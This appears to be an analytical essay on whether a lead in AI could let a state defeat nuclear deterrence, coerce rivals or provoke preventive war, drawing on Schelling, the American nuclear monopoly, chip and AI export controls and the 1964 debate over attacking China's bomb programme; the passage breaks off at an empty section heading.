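The clearest wartime example of AI-assisted targeting comes from the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence against its software, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late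 November.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. The war showed that an army with AI can attack many targets very quickly, but not that it can be sure what is at each of them, which is the harder part of a strike on hidden nuclear weapons. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

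Pruet and colleagues describe two further possibilities that nobody has yet demonstrated on a large scale. First, AI could work out a rival's secrets without stealing them. Academics independently discovered public-key cryptography, a way to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, years after British intelligence had done so in secret. A good enough AI might likewise rediscover a rival's weapons physics. Second, AI could plan further ahead. A commander whose software looks twelve steps ahead can lure a rival whose software looks only nine ahead into a move that seems attractive for ten steps but turns out badly on the eleventh.

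An enemy can defend itself against a better planner by being unpredictable. Fearon notes that no computer can predict a general's route of attack if the general chooses it by tossing a coin in private. Weisiger makes a similar point about the German conquest of France in 1940. The plan worked, but the French and British could have cut off the attacking army if they had reacted sooner. A superhuman planner might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have risked failure.

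### What slows a new weapon down

An army has to turn a good idea into equipment that its soldiers can use. Fearon gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. People must still design production lines, buy parts and settle many small disputes between organisations with different aims. The armed forces must then change their doctrine and train people. He suspects that the greatest military benefit will go to whichever country uses AI to improve its whole defence industry, and that doing so depends more on good government than on having AI first. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, saying in effect that new capabilities are no use to an organisation that cannot absorb them.

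Testing also takes time, and Weisiger expects it to matter especially for AI. Current systems can solve hard problems but still fail at easy ones. A military AI might have similar blind spots when first deployed, and an enemy would have a strong reason to look for them.

AI could shorten many of these steps by doing the design work, the paperwork and the simulations. It has less effect on how long it takes to pour concrete, launch satellites or train crews. The value of a lead therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from physical work. A country whose robots could also build the factories would avoid more of these delays, but its rivals would probably see the factories being built.

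### Nuclear retaliation and how AI might defeat it

A state has a second-strike capability if it can suffer a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. The United States spreads its weapons among missiles in underground silos, bombers and submarines. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. Each country wants enough weapons to survive any attack to make attacking pointless, so the number of warheads that would survive matters more than the number it owns.

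On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker could destroy all the victim's nuclear weapons first, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could cut the communications that leaders need to order retaliation. Or it could shoot down whatever the victim launched. An attacker could combine these methods, so that missile defence had to stop only the weapons that survived the first strike.

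The defender can also launch before the attacking warheads land, which is known as launch on warning. Several nuclear states plan for this. An attacker therefore has to destroy silos, trucks and submarines within minutes of one another, or blind the sensors that would detect the attack.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Searchers mostly have to listen, but the sea is noisy and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

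AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from underwater microphones, magnetic sensors and satellite radar that would mean nothing to a human analyst. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Govind Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this could work. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres, which covers normal operating depths, but only in clear weather. Since satellites would lose track of a submarine between sightings, underwater drones would have to follow it.

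A slow submarine under cloud might escape both kinds of satellite. Winter-Levy adds that drones have limited endurance and that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. Defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay near home, where their own navies can remove foreign equipment. Fearon mentions that a country afraid that submarines will become easy to detect at sea could do something even simpler and keep its missile submarines in a large lake.

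The United States once held a temporary advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. Even then, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

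Missile trucks are more exposed. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at sorting such data. Software could learn to recognise the trucks from photographs of Chinese military parades. The more it narrowed down a truck's location, the fewer warheads would be needed to hit the truck. Crews have traditionally moved at night or under cloud, but Pimpale notes that radar satellites can image the ground in both conditions.

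Countries with truck-mounted missile launchers have cheap ways to protect them. They can cover roads with netting, use tunnels, drive faster or send out decoys that look and move like real launchers. In a crisis, they could shoot down satellites and move the trucks through the gaps in coverage. Most of this requires no advanced AI, so a defender far behind in AI could still leave an attacker uncertain where the launchers are.

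### Disabling command systems

A president who has working missiles but cannot reach their crews may be unable to retaliate. American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Cyberattack looks like the most promising way to use AI to disrupt such a network, since better software will not help an attacker destroy a bunker 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy thinks hacking could at least delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for the submarines and trucks that carry missiles.

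An attacker cannot rehearse a cyberattack on the rival's real networks, because the rival might discover the intrusion and take it for the start of a nuclear war. It would have to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge of a very secret system. Nuclear states can also "air-gap" important computers, isolating them from outside networks, and Weisiger argues that even AGI would have no reliable way round this. Air-gapping can fail, however. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached computers that were not connected to the internet, probably on a USB drive. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a trend of states putting AI into their command systems. This also gives attackers new software to deceive.

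Cutting off a nuclear-armed rival's leaders from their forces may not prevent retaliation, and could even trigger it. British submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

### Missile defence

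A missile fired between the United States and Russia or China takes less than 30 minutes to arrive and travels through space at about 20 times the speed of sound. A defence system has to detect it, predict its path, tell the warhead from decoys and hit it. American defences could probably stop a single missile, but a large salvo would overwhelm them. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

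AI could better predict missiles' flight paths, sort warheads from decoys and help design lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn what decoys look like, and rivals can hide theirs or behave misleadingly during missile tests to spoil the training data. They can also build missiles that change course in flight.

Even a perfect missile shield would leave a rival other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. Fearon asks why a country that cannot keep out smuggled drugs should expect to keep out small nuclear bombs. Ukraine has already hidden weapons inside an enemy's territory, smuggling drones deep into Russia in 2025 and using them to attack airfields.

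### Whether cheaper engineering could break deterrence

Pimpale thinks the obstacles are mostly financial. Planners dropped Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s proposal to station interceptors in orbit, because of its cost. He argues that if AI did most of the engineering, military equipment could cost a tenth as much by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space, as well as the satellites and drones needed to hunt submarines, while its rival would still pay the old prices for new missiles and silos.

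Pimpale's figures do not quite support a tenfold saving. In the accounts he uses, from the American rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, the remaining costs, mainly production, would still be 31 to 51 percent of the original total, so the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, they would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects some savings there, because engineering and testing account for much of the price of specialised parts, but materials and factory work would also have to get much cheaper.

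Even making interceptors ten times cheaper might not be enough. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a tenfold saving would only bring the two prices level. He also imagines an interceptor at $100,000, a hundredfold fall. The rival could meanwhile add decoys, which cost far less than missiles. These prices are only illustrations, but they show how much cheaper defence would have to become before a rich state could outspend its rival's deterrent.

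Physical limits may matter as well as cost. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that locating every hidden weapon from incomplete and misleading data may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, and he allows that AI may invent methods nobody has thought of. Fearon objects to relying on that possibility, because if AI may do anything that physics permits, it could also brainwash the rival's leaders, and no policy could protect against that. He therefore asks which specific capability would defeat retaliation, and what the other side could do about it. This makes the argument manageable, but he could underestimate a superintelligence whose most useful inventions were ones people had failed to imagine.

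### How certain an attacker could be

Before launching a disarming strike, a leader would want to know the chance of destroying every weapon. If an attack destroys each of n hidden launchers independently with probability p, the chance of destroying them all is pⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
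| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

If an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, it has about a 60 percent chance of destroying all of a rival's ten launchers, but is almost certain to miss at least one of a hundred. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all hundred, it needs a 99.9 percent chance against each, and it would still run a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation.

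Nobody could tell a leader the true value of p, the chance of destroying each launcher. Suppose intelligence officials think 95 and 99 percent are equally likely. The overall chance of destroying all hundred launchers is then about 19 percent. If they instead believe the figure is 99.9 percent, but see a one-in-ten chance that the enemy has some trick that lowers it to 95, the chance of at least one launcher surviving rises from about 10 percent to 18. Better sensors and missiles would do little to reduce that 18 percent risk, which comes mostly from the possibility that the 99.9 percent estimate is wrong. The attacker could test each piece of equipment but never the whole operation. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

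The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because a single decoy design or software fault could save many launchers at once. Shared failures make complete success more likely for a given p, but they also mean that more launchers survive when an attack falls short. In the extreme case where all hundred launchers share the same fate, a p of 95 percent gives a 95 percent chance of destroying all of them and a 5 percent chance of destroying none, so the average number of survivors is still five.

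One surviving submarine could ruin an otherwise successful attack, since each may carry as many as 200 warheads. If a missile defence had a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, it would have only a 13 percent chance of stopping all 200. On average, two would get through.

Whether that is too many is a political question. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, says her guests think a 95 percent effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged. Many academics agree that the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters once a few warheads can destroy several cities. But American policy has long followed damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that thinks this way might value an AI-assisted strike that fell well short of perfection, and its rival would have to take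 that into account.

### If AI improves faster than rivals can respond

Countermeasures work only if the defender has time to adopt them. Winter-Levy thinks the important comparison is between how fast AI gives the leader new military abilities and how fast its rival adapts. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, a rival might be vulnerable until it could build more launchers or secure its networks.

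Such a breakthrough would be hardest to notice if it came in software. A state that suddenly got much better at interpreting its existing satellite images would give little outward sign of it, but it would still be limited to what its existing satellites and sensors could see. Pimpale's orbiting interceptors and fleets of drones could do more, but other governments would watch them being launched and might respond with more weapons, or even with a preventive attack. The leader therefore has to choose between a secret advantage built on today's equipment and a larger one that takes years to build in plain view, while a usable disarming strike probably requires both surprise and thoroughness.

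Countermeasures also carry risks. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents. A government afraid of losing contact with its forces might let junior officers launch missiles, which protects its ability to retaliate but makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

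### Rivals with small arsenals and states with none

A small nuclear arsenal is more vulnerable to a better-equipped attacker than a large one. Russia has far more weapons to hide than North Korea, and the table shows how quickly an attacker's chances improve as the number of launchers falls. Missile defence also works best against a small number of missiles. A state with a few launchers might therefore lose confidence in its deterrent long before Russia did, although the attacker would still risk losing its own cities if it had missed even one launcher.

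A lead in AI is much more useful against a state without nuclear weapons, because the leader doesn't need the near-perfect knowledge that a disarming strike requires. It can miss some targets, lose some aircraft and correct its mistakes in the early weeks of the war. The 2003 invasion of Iraq showed how badly an unprepared army can do against a modern one, and Weisiger expects AI to widen that gap. He thinks the leader would also have an advantage over an advanced army without AGI, but a smaller one.

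Some fights fall between these cases because they are over territory that a nuclear state wants but would not risk destruction to keep. Fearon thinks the first country to make good use of AI on the battlefield might win some of these. He gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI helps disable American forces in the western Pacific at the outset. The United States would still have its nuclear weapons, but Taiwan has none, and a fast conventional victory might leave the United States to choose between accepting the loss and escalating.

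## Whether a superior state could make others obey

A state that can win a war may still fail to get its way. If it wants another government to close a laboratory, hand over chips or accept inspectors, it needs that government's cooperation. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. An army uses brute force when it seizes a city or destroys a missile base, and only the enemy's strength can stop it. Coercion means threatening to hurt the enemy so badly that it chooses to comply.

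Brute force can achieve only what needs no help from the victim. Schelling illustrates this with unarmed combat, where a blow can knock a man out but a painful hold makes him walk to jail.

### What a threat needs in order to work

Making someone act is usually harder than stopping them. A driver who parks across a road has already made a deterrent threat, because anyone who wants to get past must choose to hit him. A driver who threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves still has to carry out the threat, and both drivers know he would rather not. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the book, Schelling coined the word "compellence" for this second, more active kind of threat.

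The target has to believe the threat, and often the only way to convince it is to start carrying the threat out. A state trying to compel another therefore tends to apply pressure until the target gives in, as in a blockade, and it must be able to bear the strain for that long. A huge bomb suits this purpose badly, because nobody believes the threat until the bomb has gone off and done its damage.

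The target also has to know what it must do and by when. "Go back" is less clear than "stop where you are" because it leaves open how far. The deadline must be long enough for the target to comply, but without one the target has no need to act. A demand to stop developing dangerous AI would be very unclear because it wouldn't specify which laboratories it covered, how many chips the target could keep or who would check.

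Finally, the target needs some assurance that giving in will end the pressure. A state practising deterrence gives this assurance every day that it doesn't attack. A state that says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" also has to convince the target that it won't then demand a second mile.

These conditions fit into a simple inequality, which is not Schelling's own. Let h be the harm the leader threatens, p the chance that the target suffers it after refusing, q the chance that it suffers the same harm even after complying, and c the cost of meeting the demand. The target does better to comply if

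c < (p − q) × h

Suppose the harm h is 100 and the target would lose 30 by meeting the demand. If p is 50 percent and q is 10 percent, the right-hand side is 40 and the target should give in. If q is 40 percent, the right-hand side falls to 10 and the target should refuse. Doubling the harm would raise it only to 20, so the target should still refuse. A growing lead in AI would raise h, but it might also raise q, because a government that has surrendered its chips or weapons is less able to resist the next demand.

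### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a decisive lead in AI is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Japan surrendered days after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, count this as one of three plausible cases in which nuclear compellence worked. They stress that Japan's leaders had not expected the bomb when they decided to fight on. But the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week, and historians still disagree about how much each event contributed to the surrender.

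Washington got much less from the Soviet Union. American leaders wanted freely elected governments in eastern Europe and international control of atomic energy. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, but his first postwar talks with them, in London in September 1945, ended without agreement. In 1946, Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have given up its bombs once international inspection and control were in place. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

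In June 1948, Soviet forces cut the road, rail and canal routes to West Berlin. A state without nuclear weapons was trying to coerce the only state that had them. President Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones he sent could not carry them. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American nuclear monopoly had not deterred him from starting it, though it may have helped deter him from attacking the supply planes.

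Iran is the best candidate for a case of successful pressure on Moscow. Soviet troops left northern Iran in the spring of 1946 after American and United Nations protests. Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

The United States had practical reasons not to attack. It had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. By 1947 it had also cut its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million, while the Soviet army could probably have overrun western Europe. In May 1949, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that this would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself force a surrender. Truman also had moral objections. He told advisers in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed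 women, children and unarmed people.

American restraint therefore offers only limited reassurance that a state leading in AI would hold back. Some of that restraint came from Truman's scruples and the country's wish for peace, which another government might not share. The rest came from the weakness of the early nuclear arsenal, a limit that would not apply to a state able to disarm its rivals without bloodshed, as Bostrom imagined.

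### The record of threats by nuclear states

In *Standoffs* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examine 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, in which one or more states demanded a change and threatened force, in words or through actions such as moving troops. Because some states made threats jointly, the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in about 50 of these pairs. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

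| Comparison | Success rate with the nuclear advantage | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed challengers and others | 20% | 32% |
| Challengers with a nuclear monopoly over the target and all others | 16% | 33% |
| Nuclear-armed challengers and others, adjusted for stakes, conventional power and other factors | 29% | 41% |
| The same adjusted comparison, against non-nuclear targets only | 24% | 40% |

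The study finds no sign that the bomb makes threats more effective. It does not show that the bomb makes them less effective either, because the adjusted gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers could be due to chance. Sechser and Fuhrmann got the same result when they counted partial compliance as success and allowed for minor fighting. But nuclear-armed challengers succeeded only ten times, in seven separate crises, and five more successes would have brought their raw success rate close to that of non-nuclear challengers. The list also contains no American threat before 1961, partly because it leaves out demands made during wars, so it provides little evidence about the years when only the United States had the bomb.

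Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear weapons are poor tools of coercion. The weapons cannot seize territory or free hostages without destroying them. Using them would provoke a worldwide backlash. And the survival of the state making the threat is rarely at stake, so its target doubts that it would accept that backlash. North Korea kept the crew of the USS *Pueblo* in 1968 despite American threats, and Iran kept the American embassy hostages in 1979.

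Other scholars reached the opposite conclusion using the International Crisis Behavior database. As Downes and Glaser summarise this work, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal studied 36 crises involving at least one nuclear state and found that a state with a nuclear monopoly was more likely to prevail, but that the advantage shrank or disappeared if both sides had nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to win.

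Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of the crises in that database contain no coercive threat. For example, it records a 1964 hostage rescue in Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, because American planes carried the rescuers and Moscow denounced the operation. The United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. Many studies also treat the 1991 Gulf War as a coercive success, although Iraq ignored the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig defended the database as well established and noted that his finding had survived many statistical checks. The two sides partly measure different things. Kroenig asks who comes out ahead in a crisis, while Sechser and Fuhrmann ask who obeys a threat. Their question is closer to whether a state that leads in AI could make others obey.

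Their success rates can still mislead, because stronger states may ask for more. Another Duck of Minerva post gives the example of a strong state that demands 90 percent of what is in dispute and a weak one that demands 30 percent. If each succeeds half the time, the strong state gets three times as much on average. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states make harder demands, and found that 51 percent of their demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other states. Those categories are too broad to rule out the problem, since demands for a border village and for a province both count as territorial.

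Downes and Glaser think both camps have drawn conclusions that the evidence cannot support. They find that most threats by nuclear states had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Only ten since 1945 did, and about 30 percent of those succeeded. They also argue that a government that fears its opponent's weapons can back down before it is threatened, so the governments still resisting when a nuclear threat arrives are unusually determined. If they are right, a low success rate is weak evidence of how many governments gave way beforehand.

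### How AI differs from the bomb

Surprise is one reason to expect an AI lead to give a state more coercive power. Downes and Glaser argue that a nuclear advantage matters most when the target did not expect it. A breakthrough in AI might similarly surprise a government that entered a dispute believing the two sides were evenly matched. But the leading state would have to prove its new ability, and doing so could destroy that ability. The United States used up only one bomb in an atomic test, whereas a state that shows its software can get into another country's air defences gives that country reason to find the flaw and repair it.

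AI might also make limited punishment easier to inflict. A state could black out a region for an hour, restore the power and repeat the attack the next day, killing few people, and it might be able to deny responsibility. This meets Schelling's requirement that the threatener be able to keep going, and it would provoke less outrage than a nuclear strike. AI-directed forces could also take and hold things, which nuclear weapons cannot do. A leader in AI may therefore be able to obtain more than the poor record of nuclear threats suggests.

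But governments don't always give in when defeat is nearly certain. Iraq in 1990, Serbia in 1998 and Afghanistan in 2001 refused demands from the United States and its allies, which had far stronger conventional forces. It took a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, a NATO bombing campaign to force Serbia out of Kosovo, and another war to remove the Taliban from power.

The comparison with nuclear threats fails completely if the leader can disarm its target, because it then needs neither a credible threat nor a clear demand. Schelling lists disarming, confining and denying access among the things force can do without the victim's consent. A leader able to find and destroy every large data centre abroad could keep other states from building advanced AI whether or not they agreed. If the target had nuclear weapons, the leader would first have to defeat its second-strike capability. After disarming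 a country, the leader would still need cooperation to collect taxes or run factories there, but it could threaten the country at very little risk to itself.

Infiltration could make threats more effective. According to Schelling, a coercer needs to know what its victim treasures and fears, and an AI that could read a cabinet's messages would help the leading state learn how much that cabinet was ready to concede. The leading state could also secretly sabotage a weapons programme. This would weaken the target without coercing it, because a government that doesn't know why its missiles keep failing cannot respond by changing its policy.

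Against a nuclear-armed rival, small steps may be safer than an ultimatum. Schelling describes "salami tactics", in which a state begins with an intrusion too minor to provoke a response and gradually enlarges it. Better AI could help a state probe networks or borders constantly while stopping short of whatever triggers retaliation. The method can fail badly if the state misjudges what its rival will tolerate, as the Soviet Union did in Cuba.

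### Cutting off AI, chips and minerals

A leading state may not need force if other countries depend on what it sells. Schelling compares this to a landlord who turns off the water and electricity and waits for the tenant to leave. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and France warned that it would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops withdrew. The army depended entirely on those supplies, and the troops left. Withholding supplies hurt France without killing anyone, the demand was precise, and France could expect deliveries to resume once it complied.

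American controls on chips for China are meant instead to slow China down. Washington has not named a concession that would end them, so they work by denial more than by compellence. In January 2025, the Biden administration published broader rules that would have limited exports of advanced chips and some trained models according to destination. The rules would have let Washington reward or punish dozens of countries by changing how many chips each could buy, but the Trump administration withdrew them that May.

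China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China would ban exports of models trained on its most sensitive national data and of agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Companies would need a licence to export some other technologies, such as designs for chips built in stacked layers. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese state media outlet Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), mentions thresholds that include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable models.

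The draft would give Beijing little immediate power over foreign users because it exempts access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, along with technology that is already public. Open-source exports would get simplified licences, and DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under the interim rules within a week. China's commerce ministry denied targeting any country and said one aim was to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software. But officials can later use a licensing system to apply pressure, because they can delay or refuse an application without a new law. The draft also promises easier terms for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so joining would bring a practical benefit. AsiaOne reports that in July, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models.

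The harm from a cut-off depends on what the supplier can take back. A country that rents AI through the cloud could lose it within minutes. A country that has bought chips can use them for years, though it will fall behind without new ones. One that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it permanently. The risk will grow as governments and companies give more work to AI. If a foreign model ran a country's hospitals, ports and tax offices, losing it could do as much damage as a blockade, and much faster.

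Segal doubts that many smaller countries can escape this dependence by building their own AI. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, he thinks, even middle powers such as India and Japan may never catch up. Their best protection at present is the choice between American and Chinese suppliers. A supplier that uses access to coerce one customer gives the others a reason to leave, and Segal warns that other countries may stop trusting American AI if Washington politicises its relations with the companies. They would lose this protection if one country's AI became so much better that nobody could replace it, or if the two suppliers agreed to act together.

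The leader also depends on others. In October 2025, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, weapons and other products. Within weeks, it suspended them for a year as part of a deal in which the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended some export controls. China trailed in AI at the time, but it controlled a supply that American factories could not quickly replace.

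### Whether political limits on force would survive AGI

In an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger argues that even a crushing victory with AGI would leave the winner with familiar political problems. Like Mateusz, he points to Afghanistan and Iraq, where superior force was not enough to solve such problems. Nuclear states have often struggled against countries without the bomb, so he doubts that even a new nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes in the leader's favour.

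Weisiger is equally sceptical about persuasion. AI propaganda can make people distrust genuine messages, but he does not believe that any wording could convince soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. If people suspected that a foreign AI was behind arguments for surrender, they might resist harder, and a conquered country would be more difficult to govern. He concludes that states have less reason to race for AGI than many leaders suppose, and that the greater danger comes from leaders who believe exaggerated claims about it.

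The best answer to Weisiger is that these limits exist largely because a state has to use people to control other people. An occupying army loses soldiers and depends on voters at home, who lose patience. It also needs local officials, police and interpreters, some of whom work for the other side. AGI might replace many of the soldiers and local staff. It could monitor every street and phone in a city and direct armed machines, and the occupier would never have to bring troops home. AGI could also run factories without local workers, which would weaken Schelling's rule that force can achieve only what doesn't require the victim's help. If the population could no longer strike, desert or refuse to serve, it would lose most of its bargaining power.

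Persuasion might not require anyone to act against their interests either. The leading state could deceive a government about the facts, or bribe and blackmail the few officers whose obedience keeps that government in power. It could also choose not to govern the country. The United States needed millions of Afghans to accept a new political order, but a state that only wanted to keep others from building advanced AI could bomb their data centres and leave everything else alone.

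That answer relies on machines that nobody has built in the numbers needed. Policing a hostile country would take huge fleets of robots and drones, and resistance fighters could attack the factories and power supplies behind them. Weisiger's argument is therefore convincing for a state whose main advantage is better software, as will be true of any leader in the next few years. It is much weaker for a state with superintelligence and an automated army, because the wars he draws on all depended on human soldiers and local cooperation.

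## What a rival would do before it fell behind for good

A government that expects to fall behind for good can speed up its own AI research, steal the leader's models or bargain for limits on both sides. If none of that works, it can sabotage the leader's projects or go to war.

### Why an expected loss of power can cause war now

War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful bargain would usually leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why states sometimes fight anyway. One reason, which political scientists call the commitment problem, is that a rising state cannot credibly promise restraint. Even if it sincerely means to be generous later, nothing will hold it to that once it is stronger.

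Suppose two states are quarrelling over something worth 1 this year and a total of 10 over all later years. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning everything, and each would lose 2 in the fighting. War is worth 3.5 to either side (half of 11, minus 2), while an even split would be worth 5.5. But if the leader will soon be strong enough to take everything, its rival can't count on receiving half of the later 10. The leader can reliably offer at most this year's 1, so the rival does better to fight. It would prefer to wait only if it expected to lose more than 4.5 in the fighting. The loss from nuclear retaliation would normally be far greater than that, unless the rival's leaders thought they were about to lose their country anyway.

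The United States could promise never to use superintelligence to overthrow China's government. Oscar Delaney, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once international pressure no longer worked on it. One option he considers is to design American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. He suspects that the United States would not accept such a strict limit on itself. China would also need a way to check that the rule was there and that no engineer could remove it.

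### When a government might attack

A preventive attack on an AI programme makes sense only if the attacker expects the programme to leave it powerless, can tell when that point is approaching, can delay the programme by force, and is willing to accept the retaliation. These conditions are hard to meet together. A government that strikes before it has proof of the danger may start a war over a harmless programme, but waiting for proof leaves less time to act.

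Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. RAND later published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that this version finds war most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. It also matters whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a government that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to fight.

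Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, although most discussion assumes that the follower would strike first. A leader that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might feel better protected against retaliation, whereas the follower would be guessing about both.

Some American analysts already take this possibility seriously. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote a 2026 report for the think tank CNAS on the choices facing Washington and Beijing before and after either has AGI. He has urged American agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres, to stop China from getting AGI.

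### The American decision not to attack China's nuclear programme

The United States faced a similar choice in 1963 and 1964, when China was close to building its first atomic bomb. President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable. In July 1963, he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the nuclear test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also considered sabotage, air strikes and a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

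In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against an attack on China's nuclear program. He expected China's arsenal to be small and vulnerable, so it would not greatly change the balance of power or make China more reckless. Even a successful strike would probably delay the bomb by only a few years, and the United States could not be sure that it had found every important site. An unprovoked attack would also do the United States serious political harm.

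On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. They left open the possibility of striking if war with China broke out for some other reason.

China tested its bomb on 16 October. Although American intelligence analysts had photographs of the test site, they had judged in late August that a test probably would not come before the end of the year. They had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, which they had not thought it could produce in time.

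In 1964 the United States chose not to attack China's nuclear program, although China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Attacking American or Chinese AI laboratories today would be much riskier, and software is harder to observe by satellite than a test tower in the desert. But American officials in 1964 thought they could tolerate a Chinese bomb. A government convinced that a rival's superintelligence would end its independence might accept risks that those officials refused.

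### Mutual assured AI malfunction

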